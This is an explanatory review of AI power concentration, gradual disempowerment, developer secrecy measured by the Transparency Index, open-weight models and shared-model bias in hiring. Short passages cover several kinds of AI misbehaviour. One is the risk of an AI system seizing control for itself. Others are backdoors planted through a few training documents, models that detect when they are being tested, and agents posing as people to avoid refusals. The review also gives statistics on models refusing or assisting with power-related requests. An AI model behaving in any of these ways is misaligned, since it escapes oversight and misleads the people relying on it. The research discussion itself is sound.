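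Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a monopoly on chatbots would meet at most the first condition. A dictatorship that used AI to watch its citizens might meet the first two within its borders but still fall when its ruler died or the army changed sides. Stead and Hobbs think AI could also prevent the regime from falling in these ways, by replacing the generals and officials on whom rulers depend.

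A group trying to seize power with AI would need several things to go right. Its AI systems would need control of weapons and public offices, which armies and legislatures can withhold. The group would also need a lead that its rivals couldn't close, although the lead in AI has passed between developers repeatedly so far. And it would have to trust its AI completely, having removed the people who could stop it. A system capable of taking over a country might keep control for itself, which would leave everyone else little better off. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but describes its scope as highly uncertain.

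### Would a model refuse to help?

A model that refused to help with a power grab would partly substitute for the soldier who refuses an order. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for advice. Each request came from an individual who wanted to change who holds power over something, from a job to a country's laws, and who left the method open. In one, a new graduate wants to become the licensing officer at a national research archive, a post that would replace a vote of all contributors. A separate model judged whether each answer gave any significant help.

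| Request | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – when an individual would lose it | 13.8% |
| – when a society would lose it | 41.3% |

Every model's refusal rates followed the order of the first three rows. The refusal rate for requests to take power was also 6 percentage points higher than the first two rates combined, so the models seem to respond to the transfer of power itself. Another 192 requests touched on other sensitive subjects but shifted no power. The models refused 20.3% of these, and that rate didn't rise with the number of people affected.

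Some models refused about 1% of the power-related requests and others about 35%, so a person who gets a refusal can get around it by trying another model. More than half the time, models gave some help even with requests to take power from a society. That isn't necessarily a fault, since ordinary ambition includes competing for powerful posts, and a model that refused to advise any candidate would be useless in politics.

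Martorell and colleagues also varied the nationalities. Models refused less often when someone else wanted to take power from the United States than when an American wanted to take it from others. But they favoured Americans when nobody would lose. They showed no overall bias for or against China, though they refused more often when Chinese users wanted to take power from China's allies or from neutral countries. American and Chinese models had biases in the same direction. The gaps are small. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points when the researchers set the American side against the Chinese side. China's allies are also poorer and less democratic on average, so the models may have responded to wealth and democracy as well as to alliances.

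When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-related request. These extra refusals might slow a transfer of power to machines, or they might just encourage agents to pose as people.

PowerBench measures whether models refuse requests, not real-world effects. It records the first reply to an invented request, with reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, they refused less often with reasoning on. PowerBench also can't test the cases that worry Davidson and colleagues most, because whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals.

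### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
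3. If AI does the work more cheaply, the systems need people less, and people lose leverage over them.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to others, as when a company uses its profits to influence laws that then increase its profits.
6. People may end up unable to direct resources or events, and perhaps unable to secure basic necessities.

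A state that depends on taxes from wages needs its citizens to be educated, healthy and reasonably willing to work. If it depended on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care whether they were. Some oil-rich states have depended little on their citizens' taxes and given them little say in government, although Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 units to 100, so workers are richer, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of spending power has shrunk. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies then outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities unaffordable.

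| Argument | Observed | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small group seizes power | A few companies control the leading models and chips. Owners can change a model's behaviour for everyone within hours. | AI replaces soldiers and officials. One group gets far ahead, and nobody detects its plans or secret loyalties in time. |
| People gradually lose influence | Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and wages for about 60% of national income. AI companies lobby. | AI does nearly all work more cheaply. Wages' share falls towards zero, and voters fail to redirect the profits. |

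The forecast about work depends on AI differing from earlier machines. Those machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave no other tasks to move to. They report that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. This could mean that the economy has survived every previous wave of automation, or that people's leverage has never yet been tested.

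*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Millions of workers who lose their incomes would still have votes for some time, and they could tax AI companies, restrict data centres or slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that companies will use their growing wealth to prevent this. The 2026 midterms are slight evidence against that reply, because AI companies' political spending achieved little and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports. But those voters still had jobs, and the companies were spending a tiny fraction of what they might one day have.

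*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions able to change the arrangement. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how each of these fails. For example, a city that lets an AI system allocate housing can take the job back only while it still employs people who know how to do it.

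## What do developers keep secret, and why?

People need enough information about an AI system to tell when they should overrule or replace it. Critics argue that developers withhold much of that information. But outsiders may also fail to understand a model because the subject is technical or because nobody fully understands the model, and disclosure alone would do little to solve either problem.

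### Three causes of opacity

DataEthics' *How the machine ‘thinks’* introduced general readers to a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, of Berkeley's School of Information, on why machine learning is opaque. Burrell described three causes: a company or state may deliberately keep a system secret, people may lack the training to read its code, or the system may be so large and complicated that even experts can't follow how it reaches a result.

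Language models are opaque in three ways. Companies choose not to name the books in their training data. A rejected job applicant would learn little from the source code of the screening software, though a chatbot could now help explain it. Even specialists can explain only parts of how billions of parameters produce a particular answer.

One way to tell secrecy from scientific difficulty is to ask whether the developer's staff know the answer. They know how much computing power they used to train a model, so if the public doesn't, the company has kept it secret. They may not know why the model prefers one of two equally good CVs, and only research can change that. Some cases fall in between. If a company never recorded what its training data contains, a problem Bender and colleagues called documentation debt, it has little to publish.

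### The Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 concern its use. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data.

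Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team used an AI agent to help find public information. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the scores by about 10 points on average.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Published its main model's weights |
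| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | fell by less than 10 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 41 | −6 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No |
| Midjourney (images) | 14 | new | No |
| xAI | 14 | new | No |

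IBM met all 34 indicators on inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues infer from this range that disclosure depends mostly on each company's choices, which counts somewhat against a structural explanation. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top.

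The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, so it has more reason than a chatbot user to ask where the data came from. This fits the structural criticism's prediction that companies disclose more when large customers demand it, although Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

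A company can get a high score without telling the public everything the researchers asked about. It can earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming whoever has it. Writer got full marks for usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the researchers' sample answers, so some of its 95 points may reflect care in filling in the form. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a list of recent changes to its model as for naming its main sources of public data.

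### What companies hide most

Companies met only 15% of the indicators on the contents of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects. They met 25% of those on usage, 26% on computing power and 29% on the products, customers and benefits that result from a model. By comparison, they met 69% of the indicators on their rules for acceptable use.

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed no qualifying information about the contents of their data, which makes a model's biases harder to trace. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although news outlets have widely reported deals between developers and publishers. Ten companies gave none of the main information on the environmental impact of training. Meta did report emissions equivalent to 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Llama 4.

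Only IBM and Writer revealed what their models cost to build. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The final pretraining run cost $2 million, data processing cost $4 million, and the rest went on experiments and post-training. This supports Korinek and Vipra's warning that a figure for the final run alone can greatly understate what a competitor would have to spend, though the proportions may differ for the leading models, which are much larger than Granite.

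Companies publish more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 released results of capability tests, while four tested for risks beforehand and published the results when they released the model. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If a model was trained on a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memorization rather than an ability to solve new problems.

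The public now has more data than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found. The report finds that the public still doesn't know how common most harms are. Developers report cases of child sexual abuse material, for example, but outsiders can't tell how often people misuse models in other ways. Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly involve private reporting, so a regulator may learn about a problem while users and independent researchers do not.

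### How far has disclosure fallen?

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Changes in method account for part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 companies began writing their own reports, in which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made the standards stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

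The group of companies also changed. The four newcomers in 2025 averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, a drop of roughly 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Even that comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies whose reports the researchers had to prepare scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own.

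Still, seven of the nine companies lost points, and some stopped disclosing facts they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours without the number of chips, and it released no technical report. Mistral's score fell sharply partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

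Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

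The 2025 edition of the Index appears to be the latest, but newer evidence covers models that anyone can download. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's pretraining indicators to 41 releases and compared releases with earlier ones from the same model family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

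If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least 11 falls among 17 changes about one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence of a general decline, but good evidence that developers don't steadily improve their documentation. Totals can also hide the loss of specific information. Meta described its data processing in more detail for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2, but it never again published a list of named sources and their proportions like the one it gave for the first Llama, and someone studying a newer Llama model can't assume that the old list still applies.

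### Open weights, closed data

Developers that publish their models' weights scored higher on average in the 2025 Index than those that don't, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the best-known open-weight models, averaged only 30. A person can download, run and alter one of their models without learning what text it was trained on.

Islam and Zaman found that releases offering little beyond the weights met an average of 5.2 of the 24 indicators, while those that also offered substantial access to data and code met 16.1. Part of this gap follows from the method, since the researchers sorted the models by access to data and code. None of the 27 open-weight releases described the mix of subjects in its training data or provided the training code.

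The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the required information about the data. Some models, such as OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus, come much closer.

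A transparency score is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers asked, because a different checklist can make the same kinds of model look better. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for Germany's public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The larger version of Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42. Several models from Google, OpenAI and Meta got 31, and the average was about 27, or 64% of the maximum.

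In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that companies use the word "open" for very different degrees of access, partly to win lighter regulation. They added that even generous openness does little to redistribute power, because building and running large models still takes scarce computing power, data and labour. They are largely right about power, but open weights do help researchers. Sun and colleagues could replace a Llama model's internal representation of "black" and "white" only because Meta had published the weights.

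Even complete openness doesn't let outsiders verify everything. Users of ordinary open-source software can often compile the published code and check that the result matches the program they were given. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't work for a large language model. Training is partly random, so repeating it with the same data and code gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat it anyway. Verifiable training has worked for models with about a billion parameters, but it isn't yet practical for the largest ones.

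A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave, by adding a few documents to a huge dataset. Users of a fully open model therefore still have to trust its developer. This is a strong objection to treating openness as proof of safety, but it matters less for research on bias. Thaler and colleagues could compare OLMo's outputs with its training text without repeating the training, as long as OLMo's developer had published the right data.

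### Access for outside researchers

Researchers who can't get a model's data or weights can still send it prompts, and cost is often a minor obstacle. Gao's test of racial bias in hiring needed 48,048 answers from each model. Korinek and Vipra cite a price of one cent per 1,000-token answer, at which the test would cost about $480 per model. One-word answers would cost much less.

Terms of use can be a bigger problem, because many forbid people to get around a model's safeguards, which researchers must try to do to test them. In December 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney would produce images very close to frames from well-known films, and the company banned him. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of suspension or legal action discouraged such research. They asked companies to promise not to ban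 or sue people who test models in good faith.

Some companies instead offer researchers free credits to use their models. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how outsiders could get these credits. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many people had it. These programmes help, but a company that decides who gets access can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues therefore considered them a poor substitute for legal protection.

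Findings about a closed model may also be impossible to check later. Six of the 13 companies in the Index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. If a company changes a model without making this clear, a researcher whose result differs from an earlier study's can't tell whether that study was wrong or the model has changed.

### Reasons for secrecy

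Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and design, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

The commercial argument for secrecy has some force. A training method that halves costs is worth a great deal to a company only while its rivals don't have it. IBM has disclosed almost everything, but it isn't competing to build the most capable model and it advertises its openness to business customers, so its record doesn't show that a leading developer could do the same without loss. The argument seems weaker for details such as the share of training text in Spanish, which a competitor would have little obvious use for, yet only two of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit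 gave a satisfactory breakdown by language.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another motive for secrecy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, and a published list of sources could help others to sue. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone can search an open dataset for their own work, but proving what a closed model learned from is much harder. The legal risk explains the secrecy well but does little to justify it, since the people who would benefit from the information include those with a legal claim. It also puts honest developers at a disadvantage, because if two companies train on the same copyrighted books, the one that publishes its data is at greater risk. European law now requires both to publish a summary of their training content.

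Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw data. Text from the web includes names, addresses and medical details, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want others to read. But privacy doesn't justify withholding totals and categories. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models, and Partnership on AI concludes that companies that run their own services can report how people use them without compromising privacy.

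The strength of the security argument for secrecy depends on what a company would disclose. Google warns that attackers who know its data sources could plant harmful text in them. Publishing a model's weights is riskier, since people can cheaply remove its safeguards and the developer can't take back the copies. Zingg and colleagues add that developers have no quick, reliable way to repair a model after someone finds a weakness, so openness may help attackers more than it does with ordinary software.

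Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, but neither received credit for disclosing anything about the contents of its training data. A company worried only about security would probably be more willing to name the languages in its data than to describe its defences, so commercial and legal motives seem to matter more than security in keeping that data secret.

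Some secrecy protects the public. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and it finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. Publishing the method could help criminals attack systems whose owners haven't had time to replace the vulnerable algorithm. The developer could instead tell the government first, then announce that a weakness exists while keeping the method secret. The announcement would give those owners a reason to replace the algorithm quickly.

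A government cybersecurity agency would still have to examine the evidence and confirm the discovery, because the public would need more than the company's word. The case for withholding the method would weaken as people moved to safer algorithms. In the meantime, one company and some government officials would know about a weakness that nobody else could examine. That secrecy would do real harm, but much less than an early release could.

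### Would disclosure make companies accountable?

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They described ten limits of transparency. For example, information achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it, and a company can publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. Disclosure may also leave individuals to read the documents and protect themselves. The system may change before anyone has finished studying it.

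A job applicant who learns that an employer screens CVs with a biased model is in this position. The applicant can't choose another model and may not be able to afford to look for work elsewhere. *Transparent to whom?*, an article from the same year, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For language models, that audience would have to include people who can interpret a disclosure and have the standing to demand a change.

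Anyone could understand Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump, and the users who exposed it could embarrass xAI in public, so the company had a reason to remove it. But xAI was already publishing Grok's instructions when the chatbot praised Hitler. Publishing them made it easier to look for the cause afterwards but didn't prevent the failure.

Transparency can also make experts' decisions worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify every decision to the public may invent reasons that sound good. They may also limit themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of understanding things that outsiders don't. A safety team under such pressure might choose a test with a simple score over a messier investigation that is more likely to find a problem. This is a reason for care in asking companies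 to justify their judgments, but it applies much less to facts such as the size of a dataset or the energy used in training, which a company can publish without changing how its experts work.

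## Do bias, concentration and secrecy make each other worse?

Keeping the size of a dataset secret may do little harm by itself. The critics' larger complaint is that secrecy lets biases go uncorrected and protects the leading companies. They also argue that a market with few suppliers spreads each supplier's biases further. If they are right, progress on one problem should help with the others. But the three problems may appear together only because the same industry produces them.

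*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and opacity as conditions that together enable environmental damage. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, which are offered as illustrations rather than evidence. Such an account can describe a link but can't test it. A link can fairly be called shown when data from experiments or real use demonstrate it, plausible when the mechanism makes sense but direct data are scarce, and unsupported when evidence is missing or points the other way.

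### One model, many employers

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. They proved that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without such a shock, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

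Suppose two employers each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. They choose in random order. A human recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. When either doesn't rank her first, she ends up far down the list.

If both employers use the algorithm, one of them hires her 85% of the time, because when it misses her for one employer it misses her for both. If each uses its own recruiter, both miss her only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so one of them hires her 91% of the time. Yet an employer that went back to its recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm would lower its own chance of hiring her from 42.5% to about 40%.

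The loss here is only six percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Theoretical work by Peng and Garg suggests that applicants can benefit from monoculture on average, because someone whom every employer wants can pick the best offer, and employers still fill about as many jobs. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), describing that work, notes that outcomes also become more variable for the people most at risk.

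Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the result outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it as

homogenisation = share of people whom everyone rejects / share whom everyone would reject if decisions were independent.

A score of 1 means no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Suppose five employers each reject 30% of applicants. If they decide independently, about 0.24% of applicants (0.3⁵) are rejected by all five. If they all give the same inputs to one deterministic model, they reject the same 30%, and the score is about 123. Out of 10,000 applicants, 3,000 get no interview instead of 24. The employers hold 35,000 interviews in both cases, so an auditor who looked at only one employer would not notice the difference.

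The 2022 experiments tested whether models that share components fail the same people. Models trained on the same examples usually did this more than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups had almost identical error rates. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. The failures of image classifiers built on one shared model overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch. The models tested were small by current standards.

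The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The software isn't a language model, but many employers used it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of applicants, which usually meant rejection. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be shut out of all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. My rough estimates assume that all the jobs were equally hard to get, but the paper's own comparison allowed for differences between jobs and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

 

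Part of the excess arose because pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several employers. Some employers also used the same model, which would give an applicant the same score at each.

The researchers contrast these results with Kline's experiment on large American employers, where repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of monoculture. Kline's team invented applicants who were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers deciding independently would often reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that none was rejected by all of them, with every applicant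 passing at least 52.

### How alike are different language models?

Having more suppliers would protect applicants only if the suppliers' models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they often make the same ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. But the most accurate models shared the most errors, even when they came from different companies.

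Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Random rankings would leave out 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants, and a single shared model would leave out 75%. Using different models therefore left out far fewer applicants than sharing one model would, but far more than random rankings would.

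Post-training may make models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. Each model read a job advertisement and two applicants' profiles, then chose which applicant to interview. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

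Most of that increase came from the post-trained models agreeing more about skills and degrees, which is what employers want. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants. Among applicants over 45, 20.1% were turned down by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of those under 35. Like the newer models in other hiring audits, these models tended to favour women and Black applicants.

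Research has shown that when employers share a model, the same applicant can be rejected by one after another, although the size of this effect in real hiring is uncertain. Concentration may plausibly also make models more biased against particular groups, but this hasn't been shown. The age penalty appeared in models from separate developers, so breaking up a dominant company wouldn't necessarily remove it.

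A larger literature examines how similar models' writing is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

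*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity between answers comes from responding to the same request. That doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in Jiang's data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer's own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers about time still mentioned a river, though neither team measured how often people would do the same.

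Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier studies most consistently point to post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, think the preference begins in pretraining. They fine-tuned a base model on examples that included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, and it still preferred to compare time to a river. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after the examples included five to seven copies of it. Both explanations could be right if pretraining creates the preference and post-training strengthens it.

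Repetitive metaphors are weak evidence about discrimination, because models can use similar words and make different decisions, or the reverse. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants appear to standardise programmers' style while their approaches to a problem stay varied.

### Can concentration reduce harm?

A shared model also spreads improvements. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues gives the example of BERT, which improved many of the language systems built on it. If 100 employers use one biased model, its developer can correct all 100 systems with one update, whereas someone would have to find and correct each fault separately if the employers used 100 unrelated models. An update to the shared model could also introduce a new bias into all 100 systems just as quickly.

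Large developers can also afford more testing. A $1 million audit adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer for a developer that sells a billion answers, but ten cents for one that sells ten million. Concentration could therefore plausibly reduce harm. But a dominant supplier also has less reason to run tests, because it has less reason to fear that dissatisfied customers will leave. Most companies in the Transparency Index published no results of risk tests when they released their models.

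### What an auditor needs to see

Outsiders can push a developer to correct a bias only if they can find it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers information such as the training data, code, internal test results and how people use the system. Each level lets an auditor answer different questions about bias.

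| What the auditor has | What it can establish | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone | Whether a model treats two matched cases differently | Gao's paired job applications |
| Weights | How the model represents a group internally, and whether changing that changes its answers | Sun's experiment on "black" and "white" in Llama |
| Training data and earlier versions | Where a bias probably came from | Thaler's comparison of OLMo with its training text |
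| Records of real use | Whom a system turned down in practice | The pymetrics records |

A model's answers alone can prove that it has a bias, but not that it has none, because auditors test only the cases someone thought of and models can sometimes detect a test. Answers supplied most of the evidence in hiring audits, but they reveal little about causes. Bone and colleagues could trace the age penalty in OLMo to training on example answers because its developer had published a copy of the model from each stage of training. Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain why commercial models resemble one another, partly because developers keep their training details private.

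A company's pooled results can hide disparities in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records show. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally suspect discrimination only when the ratio is below 0.8, and pymetrics had published pooled results that passed this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed it for Black applicants, and those jobs received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. The company had agreed that it could not edit or block the research.

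The evidence shows that secrecy can hide bias. It is plausible, but not shown, that secrecy also makes systems more biased, which would require companies to correct more bias when outsiders are watching. Openness doesn't guarantee a better model. IBM scored highest in the Transparency Index, yet its Granite 4 had the largest shift against older applicants in Bone's study, from no gap before post-training to a gap of 10 percentage points after it.

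Bias may also encourage secrecy. The pymetrics researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data or recording applicants' race. This is plausible because a company that cooperates risks bad publicity that a secretive rival avoids.

### Do secrecy and market power protect each other?

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and methods, yet other developers, most of them well funded, overtook the original model within two years. A poorer newcomer would find it harder to repeat the experiments that a leading company keeps secret. Secrecy therefore plausibly adds to concentration, but the cost of chips and computing is probably a larger barrier.

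The reverse claim, that concentration makes companies more secretive, is unsupported. OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in the Transparency Index, so market pressure plausibly reduces disclosure. But that pressure comes from rivals, which a monopolist wouldn't have. A monopolist might still be secretive because its customers couldn't leave in protest, but the Index scores aren't evidence that dominance is the main cause of secrecy, since Google and Amazon scored higher on transparency than the much smaller Mistral and Midjourney.

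More competition could reduce disclosure. An employer that switched to an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would depend less on the largest American companies but would learn little more about where the model's biases came from.

### Does the chatbot tie the harms together?

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general-purpose chatbot combines many harms in one product. A chatbot usually gives a single fluent answer and hides how it chose what to include. People therefore trust it too readily and use it more, and some also use it because their employers require it. Heavy use attracts investment in data centres and chatbots, leaving less money and talent for other kinds of AI. As alternatives become scarcer, people depend on chatbots even more, and economic power becomes more concentrated.

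Ghosh and colleagues rate five classes of system on nine kinds of harm, including lost skills, environmental damage, concentrated power and lack of transparency. Chatbots built on language models are the only class they associate strongly with all nine. They don't associate specialised systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, strongly with any. These ratings are their own judgments. They don't rate social bias as a separate harm, although they discuss stereotypes elsewhere.

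Some steps in the argument have better support than others. The paper cites Jiang's work as showing that models gave one of only two answers when asked for a metaphor about time, but Schaeffer's team found 37 comparisons in its sample, although the river dominated. A chatbot could also offer several answers by default, and Schaeffer's team found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. The cycle from trust to investment to dependence is plausible, but nobody has measured it from beginning to end.

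The pymetrics case also complicates the proposal to move to specialised tools. Its software did one job and didn't converse with anyone, yet it disadvantaged Black applicants for some jobs and rejected the same people repeatedly. Outsiders could find this out only because the company shared its records. Ghosh and colleagues themselves accept that specialised tools will reproduce many of the same harms if they depend on the same concentrated computing, data and labour.

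## What do laws on discrimination and disclosure require, and do they work?

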